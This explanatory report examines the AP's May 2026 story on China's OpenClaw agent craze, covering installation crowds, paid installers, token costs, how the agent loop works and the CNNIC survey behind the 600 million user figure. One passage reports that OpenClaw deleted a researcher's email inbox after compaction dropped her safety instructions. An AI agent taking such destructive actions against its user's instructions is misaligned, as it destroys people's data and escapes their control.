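# The AP's report on China's adoption of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and the evidence on how widely they are used

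## What the AP reported and what OpenClaw does

On 6 May 2026 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published a report on the spread of generative AI in China, under a headline that called the country the "biggest testing ground" for AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Much of the report concerned OpenClaw, a free AI agent. AI agents are a newer kind of software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, operating files, programs or websites for the user. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. By March 2026 it was a craze in China, where people called installing and using it "raising a lobster", after its red lobster logo.

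The AP began with a scene in Beijing, where around 50 people waited outside a mobile internet company's headquarters on a weekday for help installing OpenClaw. Similar scenes followed for days at several events, and in March engineers also helped crowds in Shenzhen, the southern technology centre. The AP later called the Beijing gathering "the Cheetah event", without giving a date or the company's full name. The host was probably Cheetah Mobile, whose chief executive, Fu Sheng, spent a lot of time installing and adjusting OpenClaw, according to City News Service's *Latest Hot Tech Sensation Clamps Its Claws Into Public Fancy* (2026).

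The photographs published with the report were taken on other days. Captions in Newsday, a New York newspaper that ran the AP's text, date them to Sunday 22 March and Saturday 28 March and identify the software in them as RedClaw, a name that doesn't appear in the text. Several Chinese companies were releasing their own versions of OpenClaw that month, so accounts of the craze often cover more than Steinberger's program.

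### The people and the claims in the report

The AP described three people's dealings with AI. One of them, Sun Lei, a 41-year-old human resources manager, was at the Cheetah event because she worried about "falling behind in technological developments". She hoped OpenClaw could find and screen résumés across several recruitment platforms. She was there to get the software, so her account is evidence of interest but not yet of use.

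Jason Tong, a 64-year-old retiree in Shanghai and former IT engineer, had used the Chinese chatbots Doubao and Kimi for everyday questions since they came out. In early March he joined a blood glucose monitoring service that uses an AI model to generate health advice for each customer. He found the quick, personal responses helpful, and he acts on the advice himself. Tong regularly uses generative AI, but nothing the AP reported about him involves an agent.

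Only Zhao Yikang, a college student in Macao, described work he had handed over to OpenClaw. During an internship at a real estate agency in nearby Zhuhai, he used it to generate promotional videos and manage social media accounts. He also plans to start a photo services business and had AI build its website, which took less than 10 minutes and cost under 5 yuan (70 US cents). "You just need to act as a commander and tell it what to do," he told the AP.

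The AP also made much larger claims that went beyond these three people. More than 600 million of China's 1.4 billion people were using generative AI in December 2025, 142 percent more than a year earlier, according to the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government-controlled body that surveys internet use. The AP said China had become a testing ground for mass use of AI, and Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told it that Chinese users were "basically acting as real-time testers at scale". Janet Tang, of the consultancy AlixPartners, said companies were increasingly setting internal targets for using AI. The AP also linked the surge in agents to a rise in the amount of text that AI models process, citing OpenRouter, a service that gives its customers access to many models.

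Few of the examples behind the phrase "testing ground" involve OpenClaw. The others include humanoid robots, cars whose AI systems can make a restaurant reservation, and a court in Shenzhen that credited an AI tool with part of a 50 percent rise in the cases its judges processed in 2025. The examples show that people in China are trying many uses of AI, but not how many people have tried an agent. Fortune magazine ran the same text under the headline *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026), although the text contains nothing about American attitudes.

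The AP also said that broad interest in OpenClaw had not faded, even though Chinese authorities had warned of security risks such as data leaks. The national computer emergency response centre and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both issued such warnings on 10 March, according to *China's 'lobster' craze*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The AP did not give installation counts from before or after the warnings. Its judgement may well have been right in early May, but interest had faded by 1 September, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026).

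### How an agent carries out a task

A chatbot mainly answers questions, so someone who asks one how to turn voice recordings into text will get the name of a suitable program and instructions, and must then download the program, run it and save the result. In *OpenClaw*, a writer for Scientific American describes forwarding voice memos to an OpenClaw assistant, which did this work itself. It downloaded transcription software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, installed it, transcribed the memos and saved the text in a document on the writer's desktop.

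OpenClaw is a program that runs on a laptop or a rented server and connects to a separate AI model, usually one on another company's computers. The model takes in and produces text but cannot open a file on its own. OpenClaw can open files and run commands, but it depends on the model to work out which ones a task requires. The software's documentation, OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, describes how the two work together, which the voice memos can illustrate.

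The user sends the memos through a chat app, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The gateway, a part of OpenClaw that runs all the time, receives them. OpenClaw then gathers what the model will need: the new message, the conversation so far, standing instructions, notes about the user from earlier sessions, and a list of the available tools. A tool is an action OpenClaw can perform, such as reading a file, running a command or controlling a web browser.

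At this point the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details for using it. The output may also include a plan. Here the first call might be a command to download the transcription program. OpenClaw runs the command on the computer and sends the output back to the model. The model uses that output to produce the next call, to install the program, and then makes further calls to run it on the memos and save the text. If a command fails, OpenClaw sends back the error message and the model can try something else. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call, and OpenClaw passes that reply to the user's chat app.

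In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, the German researchers Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found traces of this cycle on disk. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it tasks and compared the contents of the disk before and after each one. In the session files, every tool call had an identifier, and the matching result had the same identifier, the output and a marker for errors. Each response from the model also included a reason for stopping, which showed whether the model had finished or was waiting for a tool.

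Gruber and Hilgert also stress that the same request can lead to different actions each time, because the model's choice of tools varies and depends on what has built up in the agent's memory. One user's success with a task is therefore weak evidence that another user will succeed with it.

An agent can also work for a long time without anyone watching. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw allowed a single run to last up to 48 hours by default, and users can schedule jobs that start without a new message. Ma Rui, a technology investor in San Francisco, told CNA that with chatbots, "the human still had to drive the workflow".

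The AP reported that Tencent had "integrated OpenClaw into WeChat", a Chinese phone app that combines messaging with payments and many other services. Tencent launched this integration, called "Clawbot", in March, according to Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Users could manage their email, calendar and files by messaging it.

### Free software, paid-for tokens

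OpenClaw is free to download, but the model behind it usually costs money. The companies that run models mostly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A token averages about four characters in English, according to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, though different models divide text differently.

Agents use far more tokens than a short conversation does because they call the model repeatedly. On each call, OpenClaw sends the instructions, the list of tools and the growing record of the task, along with anything new. If this material comes to 10,000 tokens and a task takes 12 calls, the model has to process at least 120,000 tokens, even if the user typed a single line. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

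Costs therefore depend heavily on the job. City News Service cited Yang Dali, who makes online content, as saying that OpenClaw produced a data sheet for 4.6 yuan, but a simple set of automated emails cost 69 yuan a night. Zhao's website, which cost under 5 yuan, was like the data sheet, a single job with a clear end. An agent that checks and answers messages all night calls the model repeatedly, and each call adds to the bill.

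OpenClaw users can avoid paying by the token by running a model on their own computer, although capable models need powerful hardware. Many people prefer to keep the agent on a cloud server, a rented computer that never switches off, which adds to the cost. CNA found Chinese providers offering these servers for as little as 99 yuan a year, so for a heavy user, tokens cost more than the server.

### Why people wanted help installing it

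In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw's official instructions, *Getting started*, promised a working assistant in about five minutes, which was realistic for a programmer. The user needed to have a recent version of Node.js, which runs software written in the JavaScript language, and to know how to use the command line, where one types commands instead of clicking on icons. The user pasted in one command to install OpenClaw and typed another to start the set-up, then chose a model provider and entered an access key.

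An access key, or API key, is a long string of characters that a model provider uses to identify which account to charge. Users get one by opening a developer account with the provider, which is separate from a chatbot account. Connecting a chat app can require a similar code. OpenClaw stores these keys in files on the user's machine, so a poorly secured installation can expose accounts that are billed to the user.

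When Gruber and Hilgert did their tests, the recommended way to install OpenClaw on Windows was through WSL2, a Microsoft feature that runs the Linux operating system inside Windows. Someone who had never used a command line would have had to set up Linux first.

An assistant that handles email needs access to the mailbox, and one that tidies files needs permission to change and delete them. OpenClaw can hold a risky action until the user approves it, and it can run commands in a sealed-off part of the computer, but the user has to know that these settings exist and what they do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had deleted her email inbox. City News Service attributed the deletion to compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and said that the safety instructions she had given at the start were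 lost in the process. Since this happened to a specialist, beginners have good reason to want an engineer nearby.

Nobody has to write code to install or use OpenClaw, but setting it up involves unfamiliar steps, any of which can fail with an error that a newcomer cannot interpret. The freeCodeCamp tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists "basic comfort with the terminal" among its requirements and warns readers that something will break eventually. Some accounts make OpenClaw sound much easier, but their descriptions fit an assistant that is already running. *The lobster in the machine*, a United Nations University blog post, says OpenClaw opened agents to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, and Gruber and Hilgert write that non-technical users can deploy it without complex coding.

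People in China gave the same reason for going to the events. Jacob Chen, who works in advertising at the technology company Baidu, told CNA that he had not installed OpenClaw himself because the process can be complicated, and that it was easier to let the engineers do it. Others paid for installation. CNA found installers charging 20 to 299 yuan on Chinese shopping and social media sites, while City News Service reported prices from 300 yuan for remote help to 1,500 yuan for a visit. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI that February. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that his next aim was an agent "even my mum can use".

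OpenClaw has become simpler to install since March, when the crowds were dealing with an earlier version. By November 2026, its *Getting started* offered Windows users an ordinary desktop app and a quick start that could find and reuse a key or login already on the computer.

### The dates, and the 600 million

OpenClaw began as a weekend project. Its first code dates from 25 November 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Steinberger changed the name more than once before announcing the present one about two months later in *Introducing OpenClaw*. In early March 2026, Tencent's installation event drew long queues in Shenzhen. A photograph in Gordon (2026), *'Raise a lobster'*, shows people lined up with their laptops at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on 11 March. The AP published its report on 6 May.

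The figure of 600 million predates the craze. It refers to December 2025, three months before the queues for OpenClaw in China, when the software was a few weeks old and had a different name. CNNIC also counted a much broader group, everyone who had used any generative AI product at least once in the past half year. Tong would have qualified by asking Doubao and Kimi questions. The AP did not claim that the 600 million were using agents, but readers could easily get that impression because the number appears a few lines after the crowd in Beijing.

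CNA found no official figures on adoption of OpenClaw itself. In March, when interest was near its height, Fu Sheng guessed that "99 percent of the public doesn't have OpenClaw". He was making a point, but taken literally, his guess would mean that about 14 million people had OpenClaw, less than a fortieth of the number in the survey.

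## Eyewitness reports of the installation crowds

The largest installation events that reporters described in March 2026 drew about 1,000 people each, far fewer than any estimate of national use. The events still did a lot to spread the craze because, as Global Voices described, footage of the crowds outside Tencent and Baidu filled news sites and social media. Chen Ze, who works in public relations, told CNA that he first became curious about OpenClaw after watching a livestream of people queuing at Tencent.

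### Tencent in Shenzhen

The best-documented event took place on Friday 6 March on a plaza outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's cloud computing arm offered to install OpenClaw for free. Sing Tao Headline's *OpenClaw︱深圳腾讯总部外千人排队求免费安装 最火AI智能体卷全球原因大拆解* (2026) gives that date and reports a crowd of nearly 1,000. Cheng Yu's *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (2026) gives the same number and places the event in the same week. City News Service reported more than 1,000 people, while Thorbecke's *China's AI lobster craze comes with claws* reported "hundreds".

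None of them explained how the crowd was counted, and several may be repeating a single estimate. The lower number could also be right for one moment in the day. HK01's *排隊養「龍蝦」？*, a Hong Kong report that draws on Shenzhen News Net, described several hundred young people on the plaza at noon, but many others had already come by then. *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* (Sun, 2026) reports that the first users arrived at 10 a.m. with numbered tickets and that hundreds of slots were taken by 11.

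The fullest account comes from one of the organisers, Zhong Yucheng, who runs Tencent's business in small rented servers. His 12 March interview with reporters appears in English in Cheng Zi's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. Zhong said Tencent first planned the session for its own staff, after employees claimed several hundred free trial vouchers in under 20 seconds. Colleagues suggested letting in outsiders, and a video announcing the event went viral two days beforehand. The team grew from 10 volunteers to about 30. They had allowed five minutes for each visitor, but explaining and fixing problems took 20 to 30 minutes on average. They completed more than 500 installations that day.

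The figure of 500 installations is more useful than the crowd estimates because Tencent's staff did the installations themselves, although it still comes from the host. It also fits the other details, since 30 helpers each finishing two or three installations an hour would reach 500 in roughly six to eight hours. So perhaps half of the people who came left with a working agent.

Accounts conflict on who was in the queue. Zhong said about 80 percent of participants had no technical background, and mentioned a retired engineer in his 60s, a mother pushing a stroller and some primary school pupils. Sun called the crowd "developers and AI enthusiasts", and Sing Tao Headline also described it as mainly developers. Zhong's team had spoken to hundreds of visitors one by one, which gives his estimate some weight, but he did not say how he arrived at it. Tencent also had a commercial interest in presenting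 OpenClaw as suitable for everyone. HK01 mentioned visitors who had travelled from Hong Kong and Hangzhou.

### Baidu, Zhipu and the later sessions

On Wednesday 11 March Baidu, best known for its search engine, held a three-hour session at its headquarters in Beijing. The photograph in Gordon confirms the date. Baidu had originally planned this event for its own staff too, and the visitors included people from nearby offices and employees' relatives and friends. CNA put attendance at about 1,000, while the Taipei Times (2026) reported that "hundreds" had queued at Baidu that week. Both numbers may be right, since far more people can visit over three hours than are in line at any one time.

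People lined up outside Baidu again on Tuesday 17 March, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026). At an event that day, a Baidu employee used a voice command to have an OpenClaw agent order coffee through the McDonald's app, and the order took almost two minutes to be ready for payment. Baidu executive Shen Dou acknowledged such limits at a company event, saying "This lobster is still not perfect," according to The Standard's *Baidu joins Chinas OpenClaw frenzy with new AI agents*. The Standard also lists RedClaw among Baidu's own agent products, so the AP's photographs of people installing RedClaw in late March may show a Baidu product rather than the original OpenClaw.

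Reuters also went to an event where Zhipu, an AI start-up, taught people how to use and train the agent. Its report gave neither the date nor the attendance, and no other account of the event has been found. The report is good evidence of what a couple of retirees there hoped for, but it doesn't help estimate the scale of the craze.

Tencent then announced free sessions in 17 cities over 40 days, with no booking required. The first three were on 21 March in Shenzhen, 27 March in Shanghai and 3 April in Beijing, according to *OpenClaw養龍蝦AI｜騰訊啟全國免費安裝計劃 覆蓋京深滬港等17城* (黃). Smaller groups also held events. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a Saturday night at a packed rooftop bar in Beijing, where people brought laptops and technicians at stands helped them install the software. Guests who kicked a jianzi,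 a kind of shuttlecock, 10 or more times won vouchers for tokens.

### What happened at a session

According to Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Hàng trăm người xếp hàng để Tencent cài miễn phí OpenClaw*, engineers at the Tencent event installed OpenClaw, connected it to an AI model and linked it to a workplace chat app such as Feishu, DingTalk or WeCom. They also added "skills", plug-ins that tell the agent how to do particular kinds of task.

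Gordon and Sun wrote that the engineers installed OpenClaw on visitors' own computers. Tencent had invited people to bring computers and servers, and China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) mentions visitors carrying MacBooks, mini PCs and network storage devices. But many of the installations were on servers rented from Tencent, and those visitors used their laptops only to connect to them. Zhong said the team had set up the session because deploying OpenClaw in the cloud took some explaining. Kenh14 reported a record for Lighthouse, Tencent's small-server service, with hundreds of installations that day.

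The engineers helped for free, but "cloud servers and APIs are billed based on actual usage", according to Tencent documentation quoted by China Innovation Watch. Gao Rui, a product manager at Baidu's cloud business, told the Taipei Times that most people would probably pay "the price of a cup of coffee" to run OpenClaw in the cloud. That may be enough for someone trying it out, but running an agent all day would cost more.

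Visitors could leave with an agent that took instructions by chat message. Chelsea Dai, whose company CoreSpeed was selling ready-made agents for $20 a month at the bar in Beijing, gave the example of asking for a summary of AI news every day at 8 o'clock. More personal tasks required more work from the user. Yan Cong, a technology blogger who used OpenClaw to write scripts and prepare reports, told CNA that to save time with it, "you must understand your workflow very well". An engineer with 20 or 30 minutes per visitor could set up the software but had little time to work out which parts of the visitor's job to hand over.

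### Why people came

Many visitors came out of curiosity. Zheng Huimin, a 24-year-old student in the Baidu queue, told the Taipei Times that she wanted to see what tasks the agent could help her with. Li, a 34-year-old who worked at a technology firm nearby, told CNA she had come to see "what the hype was about". Chen Ze, who had followed the Tencent queue online, said that at first he had no specific idea what he wanted the agent to do.

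Others worried about being left behind, as Sun Lei had told the AP. At Tencent, a retired aviation engineer wanted to "keep up with the times", according to Thorbecke, who took the remark from videos Tencent had shared. Vinko Zhao, who helped organise the evening at the bar, told Ruwitch that many people did not really know what OpenClaw was but were anxious about not having it. Chen Yunfei, an AI developer who wrote a popular guide to the software, also thought fear of missing out was a big driver of the craze.

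Thorbecke quotes an unnamed analyst who went further and called the craze "grassroots career panic, turbocharged by companies with something to sell". The visitors' comments only partly support this. Sun Lei expressed a similar worry, but several of the people quoted had already retired, and a fourth-grader at Tencent wanted help with his homework and games. However, reporters chose whom to quote, and a worried office worker may be less willing than a pensioner to talk about losing a job.

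Bai Yiyun, who attended the Zhipu event, told Reuters that she wanted to start a side business in retirement. She had heard of people using agents to pick stocks, buy lottery tickets and open online shops, but did not know whether any of them made a profit. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker at the same event, had recently begun training an agent and hoped it would organise his knowledge of his industry better than a chatbot could.

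### The trade in paid installation

People who could not get to a free session, or did not want to queue, could hire an installer. Sellers advertised on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, the shopping site Taobao and the social media app Xiaohongshu, also known as Rednote. Their prices in March depended mainly on whether the installer worked remotely or came to the customer's home.

| Service | Price in yuan | Reported by |
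|---|---|---|
| Installation packs and tutorials on second-hand sites | 8–50 | Sing Tao Headline |
| Remote or in-home help on Xianyu and Xiaohongshu, including removal | 20–299 | CNA |
| Remote installation | 50–300 | Cheng Yu, HK01 |
| Home or on-site visit | 500 | HK01, Gordon |
| Home visit advertised on Xiaohongshu in Shenzhen, Guangzhou and other cities | 300–1,000 | Sing Tao Headline |

Most of these are asking prices, and many buyers probably paid much less than the highest. Deals on Xianyu averaged 37.38 yuan (about $5) over seven days in early March, according to HK01, but that average may include sales of tutorials as well as help from a person.

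HK01 found a Taobao listing that offered remote installation of OpenClaw for 50 yuan and had more than 600 buyers. China Innovation Watch reported over 1,000 orders at the busiest Taobao shop. A programmer in Beijing who began installing OpenClaw as a side job ended up with more than 100 staff and 7,000 orders.

The newsletter Tech Buzz China cited home visits at 1,000 yuan and argued that demand must be real if people will pay a stranger a day's wage to install free software. Payment is stronger evidence of demand than standing in a free queue. But 1,000 yuan was at the top of the price range, and customers paid before they could tell whether the agent was useful to them. Cao and Jiang reported in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that some soon paid again to have it removed.

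### Interest, difficulty and later use

The queues are good evidence that people well beyond the software industry wanted to try OpenClaw. They are also evidence that it was hard to install, since people who could install it themselves had less reason to queue. Cao Junwei, a product manager at Tencent, told reporters that many users were getting stuck at the first step, which was why the team had started offering its service in person, according to HK01.

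The size of a queue therefore depends on how hard OpenClaw is to install as well as how popular it is. On the day of its first session, Baidu (2026) announced DuClaw, a service that let people use OpenClaw through a web page without installing anything. As such products spread, the queues could have shrunk even if interest had not. The crowds also didn't include people who installed it at home. Sing Tao Headline put the number of OpenClaw users on Tencent's cloud at more than 100,000 in early March, and the 500 installations on the plaza were about half a percent of that number.

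Tencent, ByteDance and others offered free installation to attract customers for their cloud services, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026), so they stood to gain from a large turnout. Zhong denied that Tencent had planned its event as marketing, saying, "Honestly, we didn't think that far ahead at the beginning." Even so, free expert help makes people more willing to try something they might otherwise have skipped. At Baidu, visitors could also win plush lobsters from a claw machine. Its crowd was a particularly poor sample of the public because many of the people there worked for Baidu, knew someone who did or had an office nearby.

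None of these reporters checked a month later whether the visitors were still using the agent, and no later follow-up is known. Zhong said Tencent did not track token use in detail, for privacy reasons, and could say only that overall computing use had risen. At the bar in Beijing, the AI blogger Xian Yu told Ruwitch that at least half the crowd would never end up using OpenClaw because it was too technical, but this was a guess made at the event.

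The closest thing to a follow-up is Tencent's announcement in September that it would close QClaw, its one-click version for ordinary users, in December. Many people tried QClaw and soon stopped opening it, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site that gives no figures. QClaw's users may also have differed from the people in the queues. People who waited two hours for an engineer may have been more determined to keep using the agent, but they may also have found it harder to fix without the engineer.

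## The official survey behind the 600 million figure

The 600 million figure comes from a telephone survey that CNNIC conducts twice a year. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), its 57th statistical report on the internet in China, put the number of generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population. CNNIC released the report on 5 February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

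CNNIC counts anyone who has used generative AI at least once in the past half year, so someone who asked a chatbot one question in August counts the same as someone who works with one all day. Its definition of generative AI is also broad, covering technology based on rules or algorithms as well as models. CNNIC does not explain how respondents should treat borderline cases, such as an AI summary at the top of search results.

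### How CNNIC makes the estimate

The survey covers residents aged 6 and over in the 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of mainland China who have a mobile phone or a home landline. CNNIC samples each province separately and divides the interviews among its cities in proportion to their population. It generates mobile numbers by adding random four-digit endings to every mobile prefix in a city, then shuffles the list and calls the numbers in order. It generates landline numbers the same way but calls only residential ones.

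The people who answer never match the population exactly, so CNNIC weights their replies. If too few people over 60 in a province take part, for example, each of their replies counts for more. Provincial statistics offices supply the population figures for this weighting. CNNIC can then turn a share into a number of people, so 42.8 percent of about 1.406 billion becomes 602 million.

An appendix gives a maximum sampling error of 0.64 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, for figures such as the share of people who are online. If the same margin applies to the share who use generative AI, it amounts to about 9 million people either way. CNNIC does not give the total number of interviews. A simple random sample would need about 23,400 people to reach that margin (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0064²). The real sample may well be larger, because weighting usually makes a sample less precise.

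The margin of error accounts only for chance in which numbers CNNIC called. It does not account for people who hang up, and CNNIC publishes no response rate. Weighting by age or province would not correct the result if, within each age group, keen users of new technology were more willing to talk about it. CNNIC also doesn't explain in the appendix how interviewers question young children. Citing a study it did at the end of 2005, CNNIC assumes that almost everyone online has a phone, which is probably a safer assumption now than it was then.

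Other results from the same survey suggest that the real uncertainty is greater than 9 million. CNNIC's estimate of online education users fell from 355 million in December 2024 to 293 million in June 2025, then rose to 327 million in December. Some of that change may be real, but it seems unlikely that 62 million people stopped and more than half that number came back within a year. Even if the estimate for generative AI were 62 million too high, there would still be about 540 million users.

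### Most of the growth came in early 2025

| Date | Users (millions) | Share of population | Increase over six months (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 | 17.7% | – |
| June 2025 | 515 | 36.5% | 266 |
| December 2025 | 602 | 42.8% | 87 |
| June 2026 | over 700 | over 50% | about 100 |

The two December totals come from CNNIC's regular statistical reports, while the June totals come from separate reports on generative AI. China Daily covered the June 2025 report when CNNIC released it that October.

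The number of users rose by 353 million during 2025, from 249 million at the start of the year. CNNIC puts the increase at 141.7 percent, which the AP rounded to 142. Three quarters of the increase, or 266 million users, came in the first half of the year, when the total grew by 107 percent. It grew by only 17 percent in the second half. The growth rate that the AP quoted in May 2026 therefore mostly reflects growth in the first half of 2025.

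The timing points to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model became very popular around Chinese New Year 2025. Within 20 days of its launch, DeepSeek had more than 30 million daily users worldwide and had topped the app stores of 140 countries and regions, according to CNNIC's previous statistical report, *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025). In the June survey, DeepSeek and the chatbot Doubao were clearly ahead of every other product.

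It is much harder to work out how many of the 266 million started because of DeepSeek. CNNIC published nothing on why people began using generative AI or which product they tried first. The 30 million were daily users worldwide, so they can't be compared with the number of people in China who used any product at least once in half a year. DeepSeek's influence also extended beyond its own app, because it released its model openly and other companies built it into their products, including a writing assistant for online novelists.

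Other companies were promoting generative AI at the same time. Baidu raised the share of its mobile search pages with AI-generated content from 22 percent in January 2025 to 35 percent in April, which exposed people to the technology even if they hadn't sought it out. DeepSeek probably persuaded a lot of people to try a chatbot for the first time, but Doubao and Baidu must have reached many of them too.

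### Who the users are

Students were the largest occupational group in December 2025, at 30.1 percent of users. Company managers and staff made up 16.2 percent, the self-employed and freelancers 14.2 percent, and retired or unemployed people 14.0 percent. Only 1.3 percent were factory workers. Users were split almost evenly between men and women, and 38.6 percent had been to college or university.

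People aged 19 or under were the largest age group among generative AI users, at 26.4 percent, partly because the group spans ages 6 to 19. CNNIC also gives the ages of all internet users, so we can estimate how common generative AI is in each age group. People in their twenties, for example, were 21.3 percent of the 602 million AI users (128 million) and 12.8 percent of the 1,125 million internet users (144 million), so about 89 percent of internet users in their twenties used generative AI.

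| Age | Share of AI users | Share of internet users | Internet users of this age who used generative AI (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or under | 26.4% | 18.1% | 78% |
| 20–29 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 89% |
| 30–39 | 22.0% | 18.5% | 64% |
| 40–49 | 15.1% | 16.1% | 50% |
| 50–59 | 10.1% | 19.0% | 28% |
| 60 or over | 5.1% | 15.4% | 18% |

Generative AI was most common among people in their twenties, and nearly all of those online had tried it. Jason Tong, the 64-year-old the AP interviewed, was unusual for his age, because fewer than one in five internet users over 60, or about 31 million people, had used generative AI even once in six months.

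The slower growth in the second half of 2025 came entirely from people aged 20 or over. In June, people aged 19 or under made up 33.8 percent of users, according to CNNIC. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 174 million users in this age group in June and 159 million in December, a fall of 15 million. Over the same period, the number of users aged 40 or over rose from about 131 million to 182 million, and the number aged 20 to 39 also rose by about 51 million.

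CNNIC does not comment on the fall. Some children and teenagers may have tried DeepSeek in the spring and not gone back to it, but the fall is also much smaller than the swings in the online education figures. The growth among people over 40 is easier to believe, because it is larger and because so many people that age had not yet tried generative AI.

Some official publications mix CNNIC's June and December 2025 figures. In June 2026 the National Data Administration, a government agency, stated that 74.6 percent of users were under 40 at the end of 2025 (高, 2026, *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布*). That was CNNIC's figure for June 2025, and its December shares for people under 40 add up to 69.7 percent. The agency also reported that 457 million people used AI to answer questions, 288 million to generate images or video and 184 million as a life assistant. These numbers are CNNIC's percentages applied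 to 602 million users, so they aren't an independent estimate.

### What people use it for

Most people use generative AI to ask questions. Respondents could give more than one purpose, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Purpose | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 80.9% | 76.0% |
| Images or video | 33.0% | 47.8% |
| Text | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Work summaries, meeting minutes or slides | 29.7% | 32.5% |
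| Life assistant | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Entertainment | 23.6% | 30.1% |
| Code | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The biggest change was in images and video, but at least some of it may be due to the wording. CNNIC changed its label for this purpose from "generating" images and video in June to "generating or processing" them in December. Someone who used AI to remove the background from a photograph fits the second label much better than the first. The share for text, where the label did not change, rose by only 1.6 points.

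The 10.8 percent who used generative AI for code amount to about 65 million people. That is more than the roughly 53 million, or 4.7 percent of internet users, who told CNNIC they were proficient at writing computer programs. Another 14.5 percent said they had a basic grasp. Some of the 65 million were probably students doing coursework or beginners who had a chatbot write a short script.

### The figures published in September 2026

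On 29 September 2026 CNNIC released a report on generative AI that gave a total of more than 700 million users. The state news agency Xinhua used the phrase 据测算 ("according to estimates") for this total in its Chinese story, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), but left it out of its English story, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The phrase may mean very little, since CNNIC calculates all its totals from a sample. But the press accounts gave no exact number or margin of error, so the increase since December is known only roughly.

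The latest figures for what people use generative AI for almost certainly reuse answers from CNNIC's December 2025 survey. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, said the report drew on the latest survey data. It gave 76.0 percent for answering questions, 47.8 percent for images and video, 37.6 percent for text and 32.5 percent for work documents. All four match the December 2025 figures to the decimal place. Between the two 2025 surveys, these figures moved by 1.6 to 14.8 points. Four exact matches would be very unlikely in a new survey, with about 100 million more users.

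Other parts of the report were new. The share of internet users who had bought a smart device online in the past six months was 38.7 percent, down from 39.4 percent in December. The report also included data on app use up to July 2026, according to *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. CNNIC probably asked the question behind the unchanged 76 percent before the OpenClaw craze, so the figure is not evidence that people were still using AI in the same way afterward.

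Some news reports made further mistakes. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026), for instance, gave the 76 percent as a share of all internet users. That would be about 855 million people, well above the total number of AI users reported in the same article.

A more common problem was treating every user as a regular one. According to *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, CNNIC itself said generative AI had become an everyday helper for most people. *7亿用户之后* (2026), an article in the Chinese telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报, called it the daily choice of 700 million people. The definition of a user requires only one use in six months, so it cannot support either description.

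人民邮电报 also argued that people increasingly expected AI to get things done instead of just answering questions. It cited CNNIC's finding that the number of times people used AI assistants and AI office apps had more than doubled in a year. This is good evidence of heavier use, but it doesn't show what the apps were doing, because asking a chatbot more questions would also raise the figures.

### Time spent, and counts from app tracking

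CNNIC takes its figures for time spent from QuestMobile, a Chinese company that tracks app use. In December 2025, users of AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143.2 minutes in them, or about 4.6 minutes a day. The average was 34.7 minutes for AI plug-ins and 5.7 minutes for phone makers' built-in assistants. By comparison, internet users told CNNIC that they were online for 32.5 hours a week, or more than four and a half hours a day.

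The total time people in China spent on generative AI apps grew by 510 million hours, or 176.7 percent, between December 2024 and December 2025, which implies a total of about 800 million hours in the later month. The same calculation for short videos gives about 76 billion hours, roughly 95 times as much.

These are averages, so they could combine a few people who use AI for an hour a day with many who hardly open it. Minutes are also a poor measure of agent use. Someone might spend 20 seconds sending OpenClaw a request that takes it an hour to complete, and an app tracker would record only the 20 seconds, probably as time in a chat app.

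QuestMobile's user numbers provide a check on CNNIC's total that does not depend on answers to a phone survey. AI companies' own apps had 499 million monthly users in June 2026, 85.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026). That implies about 269 million in June 2025, when CNNIC counted nearly twice as many users of generative AI, 515 million.

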